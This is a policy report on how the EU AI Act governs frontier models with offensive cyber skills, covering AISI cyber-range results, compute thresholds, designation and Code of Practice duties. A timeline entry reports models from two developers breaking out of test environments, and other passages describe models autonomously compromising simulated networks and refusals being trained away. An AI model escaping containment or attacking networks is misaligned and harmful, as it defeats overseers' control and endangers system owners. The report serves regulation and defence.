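# Regulating frontier AI models with advanced cyber capabilities in the European Union

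## Cyber-capable frontier models and the EU law that applies to them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available or in development. During 2026, several of them became able to find software flaws, write code that exploits them, and complete long simulated attacks on computer networks with little or no human help. The main European Union law on such models is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force in August 2024. It requires developers of the strongest models to assess and reduce several large-scale risks. One of these is cyber offence risk, the risk that a model enables or carries out attacks on computer systems, for which the Act has no separate regime. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

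### Vulnerabilities and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or a system's configuration that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend, such as read a protected file or run commands on a server. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that uses the flaw to do this. Often the software's maker has already issued a fix, and the attack relies on the victim not having installed it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists.

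Defenders and attackers need the same skill because their work is identical until they have a working exploit. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests of OpenAI's model carried out in cooperation with OpenAI. The model found a memory error in a widely used open-source database system and built an exploit that ran its own code on the database server. Irregular is disclosing such flaws to the parties responsible so that they can fix them. An attacker with network access to a vulnerable server could have used the same exploit to take its data.

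*A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, says that a model that finds vulnerabilities efficiently is useful to software developers, but that malicious actors can also use the findings, faster and on a larger scale than before. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists other defensive uses, including hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response to them. Even if both sides can use models to find vulnerabilities, attackers may have an advantage, because they need only one machine on which an organisation's staff have not yet installed the repair.

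The skill is also hard to separate from ordinary programming. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, Mythos, the Anthropic model discussed below, seems to owe its strength in cybersecurity to broader abilities, since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find its flaws. A law aimed only at hacking tools would therefore miss the source of the capability, but keeping models from understanding code would remove much of what people buy them for.

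### What the tests found

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, sometimes before their release. In its capture-the-flag challenges, a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must link dozens of such steps across many machines.

One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's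 Claude Opus 4.6. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. It did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

AISI then received a newer version of the same model. It reported in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are a small sample, and the step from 3 to 6 could be partly luck, but the newer version did better on both ranges. The model's name had not changed, which is awkward for a regulator because an assessment of one version may not hold for the next.

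AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend. These figures are rough because only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and because AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Without the limit, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate the length.

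OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra go further. The company grades dangerous capabilities under an internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, in which "Critical" stands above "High". On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI made Astra the first model it had placed there, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release two days later. A model reaches the level if it meets either of two conditions:

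- with no person helping, it can discover unknown flaws of every degree of severity in many hardened critical systems that are in real use, and build working exploits for them;
- it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

"Hardened" means configured to leave an attacker as few openings as possible. As evidence, OpenAI cites a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. Those vulnerabilities might have appeared in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine. On that test, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days it discovered while working on the test. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and combined several flaws in a hardened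 operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

Irregular's results are more mixed. It set Astra 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's success rate was 63% on challenges Irregular had graded easy, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top grade, "Elite". Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the capabilities it saw did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

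That conclusion is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's, which rests on success against hardened systems. The two companies may disagree partly because they define "hardened" differently. By both accounts, Astra can find new and serious flaws in software that many organisations run. "Critical" is a company's own label and has no legal status in the EU, but it could still matter under EU law, because a company that has publicly rated its model critical will find it hard to argue to a regulator that the cyber risk is remote.

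### What a simulated network leaves out

In April AISI noted that The Last Ones, one of its cyber ranges, had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real networks often have. The model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms, and it started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but was not sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

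The institute has since built harder ranges. On 1 December 2026 it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI planted no route through it. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the protections included separate corporate, management and research domains, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. The models' only objective was to gain administrative control of the research domain, and they received no instructions on how to do it.

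GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor that OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that ran to completion, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. It said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet OpenAI's Critical threshold.

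Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the runs do not show what a member of the public could get the models to do. No human or AI security team was watching or responding. One Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off for technical reasons, and the software patches dated from before September 2026. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking through the outer machines. AISI acknowledged that the models therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise", though without login credentials (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). It plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network.

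The results may also understate the models' abilities, since better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all have improved them. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as wanting them read as "a floor, not a ceiling". Many real networks are also less secure than the simulated one, according to remarks by Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Still, he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

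The December test answers part of the questions left open in April. Careful configuration did not keep these two models out of the research domain when nobody was watching the network. No one has publicly tested whether they could get in from the open internet or whether alert defenders would stop them. For lawmakers, the question about defenders may matter less than it seems, because many hospitals, town halls and small firms have no alert defenders.

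The capability is also likely to spread, according to a guest commentary for RUSI, the British defence think tank, which points to similar work at OpenAI and at China's 360 Digital Security Group. Haigh expects open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027. He bases this on AISI's estimate that these models trail the frontier by four to six months. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw access.

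### How the AI Act sorts systems and models

The AI Act regulates AI systems, the finished products that people use, according to their purpose. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* distinguishes four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring. It puts strict conditions on high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications or running safety components in critical infrastructure. Limited-risk and minimal-risk systems face lighter duties or none.

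Classifying AI by intended purpose works poorly for a model that can write a shopping list, a tax program or an exploit, because neither its developer nor an attacker will declare hacking as the intended use. The Act therefore has a second set of rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Under these rules, a model's capabilities matter. The Mondaq commentary compares such a model to a powerful jet engine that can go into civilian or military aircraft, and may be dangerous before anyone knows which it will be used in.

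All providers of general-purpose models have some duties, mainly on documentation and copyright. A provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU in the course of business, and much of the Act depends on that event. The strictest model duties apply to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk ("systemic-risk models" below). Systemic risk is a large-scale risk that is specific to the most capable models and can spread through the EU market. A model is usually classified as a systemic-risk model because of the amount of computation used to train it.

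The legislators had cyberattacks in mind when they created this class. In Recital 110 they listed "offensive cyber capabilities" among the systemic risks, including the ways in which a model can enable the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, takes the wording as evidence of the EU's foresight. This view has some merit, since AISI reports that the best models of early 2024 could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. But a recital is part of a law's preamble. Courts and authorities use it to interpret the articles, and it imposes no duties itself. Recital 110 establishes that systemic risk includes cyber offence, but it does not specify how much capability is too much or what a provider must do when a model reaches that level.

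### The EU institutions

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office supervises those models from day to day. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which represents national governments, amend and adopt the Commission's proposals. On the AI Board, representatives of the member states coordinate how they apply the Act. The Scientific Panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. Companies and civil society give their views through the Advisory Forum, which elected one co-chair from each side at its second meeting, on 16 November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, helps member states and EU bodies protect networks but does not supervise AI models.

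### Timeline and points in dispute

- 1 August 2024: the AI Act enters into force.
- July 2025: the Commission publishes the Code of Practice, a voluntary code by which providers of general-purpose models can show that they meet their duties.
- 2 August 2025: the duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits access to selected organisations, which leaves most European authorities unable to examine it, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* describes.
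- 2 August 2026: the Commission gains the power to enforce the model duties, with fines of up to 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover.
- 3 September 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra.
- 1 December 2026: AISI publishes the Zero Energy results.
- Early December 2026: the Commission plans formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over summer incidents in which their models broke out of test environments, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, but has not opened them.

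Mythos Preview arrived during the year when providers already had duties under the Act but the Commission could not yet punish breaches. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task models can handle was doubling every 4.7 months, which would mean about sixfold growth over that year. Nobody designed the Act's timetable for that pace, and people now disagree about what to change in the law.

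Some want new rules, such as Farrell's proposal that the EU authorise systemic-risk models before they reach the market, as it does medicines. Others think the existing duties are broad enough if the Commission enforces them. People also disagree about whether the AI Office has the staff and powers to supervise these models, or whether Europe needs a new body with deeper technical skill. A third dispute is whether a model with the cyber skills of Mythos or Astra should carry obligations that other systemic-risk models do not.

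## How a model comes under the strictest rules

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those classed as posing systemic risk. Article 51 classifies models by comparing their capabilities with those of the most advanced models, using training compute as a proxy for capability. Hacking skill alone does not put a model in this class; the model must be large or generally advanced, or the Commission must designate it. Its provider must then test it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

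A model must first count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers) and it can generate language, including code, or turn text into images or video. However, a model trained with ten times that much computation does not count if it can only transcribe speech, and a smaller model does count if it performs many tasks well. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

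### High-impact capabilities and the 10^25 presumption

The text in force, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, places a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models".

This standard is relative, and the European Commission expects it to rise as models improve. A rising standard suits a law meant for the most advanced models, but it suits cyber risk less well. A model that could break into weakly defended networks in April 2026 will still be able to do so in 2029 if nobody has fixed those networks, even though it may by then be far behind the most advanced models.

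Comparing models takes time and leaves room for argument, so the law also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The amount of computation depends on both the size of the model and the amount of training data, and a company can estimate it before training starts. The Commission concedes that computation is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

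### A worked estimate

For many language models, a short formula gives the approximate training computation:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the rough number of operations per parameter for each training token, with two to process the token and four to calculate how to adjust the model. The Commission gives the formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the usual practice is to count only those "active" parameters.

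For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the calculation is 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This is 20% over the 10^25 threshold, so the presumption applies. A second model with the same number of parameters but half the tokens comes to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the presumption does not apply. On the Commission's reading, the second model's provider has nothing to notify, although it must keep monitoring its computation for as long as it develops the model. The second model might be only slightly worse than the first at finding software flaws.

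The European Commission allows an error of 30% either way. If a developer honestly reports 1.2 × 10^25, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.84 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^25, a range that includes the threshold.

The formula also covers only the main training run, while the legal figure is cumulative. It includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate synthetic training data that the provider keeps private, including samples it later discards. The smaller model in the example is 4 × 10^24 FLOP short of the threshold. If a model of the same size wrote the synthetic data, at about two operations per parameter per token, slightly more than 20 trillion generated tokens would bring the total to the threshold, even if the provider discarded most of them. Computation for safety testing does not count, nor does that for failed experiments that only gave the staff knowledge.

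### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the requirement or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. *Recital 112*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that companies reserve computing capacity long in advance, so they usually know that they will meet the requirement before they do. The Commission therefore expects providers to make their estimate before the large pre-training run begins, which means the AI Office should in principle learn of a frontier model before it is trained.

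The provider's notice to the Commission need not contain much information. It must give the model's estimated training computation, to two significant figures, and the method used to estimate it. A provider that accepts the classification does not have to describe the model's expected cyber capabilities.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), proposes that the duty take effect when a company commits resources to pre-training. It also calls for clearer guidance on how certain the company must be that it will cross the threshold.

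The rules are less clear for a model that matches the most advanced models but was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 ties notification to high-impact capabilities, and the Commission's FAQ on *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* likewise refers to providers who know they are developing one of the most advanced models. In its guidelines, however, the Commission recognises only two triggers for now: crossing 10^25 FLOP, and heavily modifying a model that is already in the class. A provider of such a model could reasonably rely on the guidelines and not notify the Commission.

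When it notifies the European Commission, a provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The most promising argument is that actual or forecast benchmark results show the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission also considers how far the computation exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has better prospects than one at 10^26.

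A provider cannot keep its model out of the strictest class by showing that the model refuses hacking requests or that only vetted companies can use it, as with Mythos Preview. The Commission treats such safeguards as ways to meet the duties that follow from classification.

The provider must still meet those duties after filing its arguments. If the Commission hears the provider and then rejects the arguments, the duties have applied since the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, and the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

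### Designation and alerts from the Scientific Panel

Designation is the Commission's decision that a particular model belongs in the class. It can designate a model whose provider should have notified it and did not, and it can also fine that provider. More important for cyber risk, it can designate a model below the threshold if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. For that judgement it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces under the title *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*:

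- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the data set;
- the training computation, or a substitute such as the cost, time or energy that training took;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its impact on the EU market through its reach, which the law presumes at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
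- the number of registered end-users.

Cyber skill fits under the fifth criterion. AISI's results on long simulated attacks, for example, are evidence about both capability and autonomy. The two criteria on users matter less, because one group of attackers can do a great deal of damage with a model that hardly anyone else uses. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another external study for the JRC, deals instead with harms that grow with use, such as bias in a model that many people rely on.

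If the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the provider's duties begin when the provider learns of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only if it gives new and detailed reasons. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets.

The Scientific Panel can prompt the Commission to act by sending a qualified alert. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must identify a contact at the provider and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may choose to use its investigative powers. It can also designate a model on its own initiative.

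Providers give no notice of models below 10^25 FLOP, so this part of the law depends on the Commission or the panel learning of them from outside tests, incidents or the providers' own publicity.

### Cases that strain the threshold

Suppose a company trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, then tunes it on exploit code to make it better at hacking. The main run takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of the threshold, and the tuning adds almost nothing. The model is still general-purpose, so its provider has the basic duties on documentation and copyright, but no presumption applies. If the company had built a model that could only search for one type of flaw, even the basic duties might not apply.

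The Commission could try to designate the tuned model, but its success would depend on what "equivalent" capabilities means. A specialist model could qualify if frontier-level skill in one dangerous field is enough, but not if it must match the frontier in every field. The text does not settle this. The first reading seems better, because the legislators named offensive cyber capabilities among the systemic risks and because designation would otherwise add little to the presumption. The question may matter less if cyber skill mostly comes with general ability, as the Mondaq commentary suggests, since a small specialist would then rarely match a frontier model even in that field.

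In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". When adding up the student's training computation, the European Commission excludes the computation used to train the teacher but includes the computation the teacher uses to generate private training data. Suppose a teacher with a trillion active parameters generates a trillion tokens for a student with 30 billion parameters. Generating the tokens takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the student on them takes about 2 × 10^23. The total is less than a quarter of the threshold, even if training the teacher took 10^26 FLOP. With five trillion tokens, the student would just exceed the threshold. If the developer published the data set, however, the computation used to generate it would not count, because the Commission excludes synthetic data that anyone can obtain.

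OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini are probably real examples. Epoch AI, which estimates how much computation goes into AI models, thinks they were likely trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025), an early summary by LexisNexis, lists distillation, more efficient training and reinforcement learning as developments that undermine the threshold.

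A model can often solve harder problems if its user pays for more computation at the time of use, through more attempts or longer reasoning. None of that computation counts toward the training figure used in the law. The effect can be large, since without AISI's token limit the newest models become too capable for the institute's task suite. Two users of the same model can therefore have very different attack capabilities, even though the legal figure is the same for both. The law partly accounts for this, because developers commonly teach a model to use long reasoning well through further training, which does count, and the Commission can consider autonomy and tools under Annex XIII.

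Under the European Commission's general test, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission looks at whether the modification took more than a third of the original training computation. For the model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 6.7 trillion tokens of further training. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. A modifier that becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties itself.

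Tuning a model for hacking, or training away its refusals, takes far less than one-third of the original training compute. Training on ten billion tokens of exploit code would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.05% of the original. The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the one-third criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking. It justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large changes affect systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should anticipate the effects of smaller changes, which is workable when customers tune a model on the provider's servers, where the provider can see what they do, but much harder when they have their own copy.

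The one-third figure is only an indication, though, and the underlying test expressly mentions systemic risk. The Commission could argue that a modification is significant enough if it uses little compute but turns a cautious model into one that will carry out cyberattacks. The firm would reply that it relied on the published figure.

### Open-weight models

A developer that uploads a model to a public repository for download in the EU places it on the market, even if the download is free. The developer is then the model's provider, and the repository's operator is not. If a developer outside the EU clearly rules out use in the EU, but another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, the European Commission treats that company as the provider.

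The Act spares providers of free and open-source models three duties:

- drawing up technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities;
- giving documentation to companies that build the model into their products;
- appointing a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

To qualify, the provider must publish the parameters and information on the model's architecture and use, charge nothing, and let everyone use, change and pass on the model. The provider may still forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, as long as the ban is proportionate. Letting people download the weights is not enough if, for example, the licence limits the model to research.

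None of the three exemptions applies to a systemic-risk model. The duties to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the training data apply whether or not a model poses systemic risk. In the worked example, an open-source developer that used 20 trillion tokens would have all the same duties as OpenAI or Anthropic, while one that stopped at 10 trillion would mainly have those two. The exemptions concern paperwork. The larger difference for cyber risk is that the second developer does not have to assess what attackers could do with its model before it releases the weights and gives up control of them.

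### How many models the threshold covers

In late 2024, the European Commission wrote in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* that a handful of companies developed systemic-risk models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers, and could not rule out that another 22 had also reached that threshold. These figures are worldwide, and some of the models may not be available in the EU.

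The count is uncertain because Epoch AI marks only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. When developers disclose too little, it often infers training computation from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold, but the estimate from its benchmark scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it.

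The list also includes models that few people would consider a hacking risk, such as the video generators Sora and Veo. GPT-4, released in 2023, is listed at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, though it calls the estimate speculative. Mythos Preview and the Astra models came out a year or more later and are unlikely to have used less than a tenth of that compute.

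*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that the number of models above 10^25 FLOP will grow to between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Many models would soon exceed even a threshold ten times higher, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The first known model above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, appeared in February 2025. Epoch AI's median projection was about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its cautious and aggressive projections for the start of 2027 were 10 and 80.

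### Computation, capability or company size

The law could use other triggers, based on a model's measured capabilities or on characteristics of its developer, such as revenue, which some US state laws use. Each would lead to different errors in judging cyber risk.

| Trigger | Misses | Catches needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Small or distilled models with strong cyber skills; gains from spending more at use | Large models that are out of date; video generators |
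| Measured capability | Models that nobody has tested, or that testers gave too small a budget | Models that do well on a test but poorly on real networks |
| Size of the developer | Strong models from small firms or research groups | Harmless models from large companies |

Measured capability is the criterion closest to the danger itself, and the JRC has commissioned work on it. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to score models in several areas, such as logical reasoning, and combine the scores into a single measure of generality. This measure would be better than computation at identifying an efficient model with broad abilities. It would not identify a model that specialises in hacking, because that model's average score could be modest.

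The main objection to a capability test is legal uncertainty. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, points out that models soon reach the top of benchmarks, that new benchmarks keep replacing old ones, and that no standard approach exists. It recommends keeping computation as the criterion for now and offering a capability test as an option. Cyber testing since then supports the objection, as AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, is already too easy for the two Astra models. A capability test also comes late, because a developer can only forecast a model's score before training it.

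A trigger based on company size would be hard to evade through distillation or clever accounting, and a regulator could apply it before a company trains anything. It would work acceptably as long as only rich companies can build the most capable models. However, it wouldn't identify which of their models are dangerous, and it would miss an open-weight model that a small firm fine-tunes for attacks.

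Computation seems the right first filter, mainly because it gives the AI Office early notice with little effort, but it is a poor final test of cyber risk. The Act combines a computation threshold with designation, which is sound in principle, provided the Commission looks for dangerous models below the threshold.

### Changing the threshold

The legislators expected the 10^25 threshold to go out of date. Recital 111, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, describes it as an "initial threshold" that the Commission should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplement with benchmarks. Article 51(3) lets the Commission do this through a delegated act, which changes specified parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. An objection from either one stops the act.

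The Commission has done work that could support a change to the threshold. From September 2024 to June 2025, the JRC ran a pool of experts on how to classify models, and the European Commission (2025) used their work in its guidelines. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators and expert groups continually assess the threshold and review it regularly. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25 and shows no change to Article 51 by the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that amended other parts of the Act. However, a consolidated text would not show whether a change is being drafted.

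Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have excluded most of the models on Epoch AI's 2025 list. The effect would be temporary, because Epoch AI's median projection is that the largest training runs will grow 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold in about 18 months. A higher threshold would also miss more small, skilled models. For cyber risk, the Commission's power to add benchmarks and indicators is more useful than its power to change the threshold. The Commission could make performance on realistic attack tests a reason for classification at any level of computation, though it would have to replace those tests about as often as AISI does.

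## What developers must do about cyber risk

Article 55 of the AI Act places four duties on providers of models in the systemic-risk class. Most of the detail on cyber risk is in the Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed but Meta has not. The Code sets out a long procedure, but it lets providers decide how much cyber capability is too much.

### The four duties

As the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page gives the text, the provider must:

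- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, which includes adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the model cause harm) and keeping a record of it;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
- track serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities;
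- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The second duty covers harm the model could cause to other people's computers, and the fourth covers intrusions into the provider's own. The two overlap when the model is good at hacking, because anyone who steals it can use that ability without the safeguards.

The basic duties on documentation and copyright also apply. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, developers must include the results of the model's evaluations in the documentation and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. For example, a firm that makes a coding assistant should be able to learn that the underlying model can write exploits.

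Article 55 does not name a hacking test, set a pass mark or define "adequate". A harmonised European standard could fill these gaps, and a provider that complied with it would be legally presumed to meet the duties it covers. Until one exists, providers may rely on a code of practice.

### Who signed the Code, and what signing changes

Independent experts wrote the Code, which has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last deals with systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

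Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as reported in Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), so its position on cyber risk is the same as that of the full signatories. Meta had already said it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Neither Meta nor the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are on the Commission's list of signatories. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have released open-weight models, which are the hardest to control after release.

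A provider has the same legal duties whether or not it signs the Code, but signing changes how it shows compliance. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that for signatories, the Commission will focus on checking that they follow the Code. This makes enforcement more predictable for them, but it does not give them the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, so the Commission could in principle still find that a signatory had breached the Act.

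A company that does not sign the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code and accounting for the gaps. The Code is therefore likely to be the standard even for Meta. The European Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about what they do. Meta has a risk framework it could present. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the Code with the frameworks of five developers, including Meta.

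Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, and signatories would then be invited to sign the new text. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The delay matters little for cyber risk, since Mythos Preview and the Astra models came out after the 2025 date.

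### An imagined model: framework and scenarios

Suppose a company that has signed the Code already has one model on the EU market and is training a stronger one called Kestrel. Training Kestrel will take more than 10^25 FLOP, and in early tests it finds unknown flaws in common server software and links several steps of an attack. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available as a copy of the official text from the Future of Life Institute, sets out the company's commitments from this point on.

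First, the company needs a safety and security framework, a document on how it manages systemic risk across its models. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about Kestrel and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office must receive an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The framework has to state, among other things:

- when in development the company will run quick, partly automated tests;
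- what levels of risk it distinguishes, and what safeguards each level would need;
- when it expects to have a model that goes beyond the highest level any of its models has reached;
- who in the company is responsible for which risks;
- whether governments or other outsiders have a say in the decision to proceed.

The forecast in the third item could be valuable for cyber risk because it would give the AI Office notice of a jump in capability before anyone can measure it. The company may express the forecast as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

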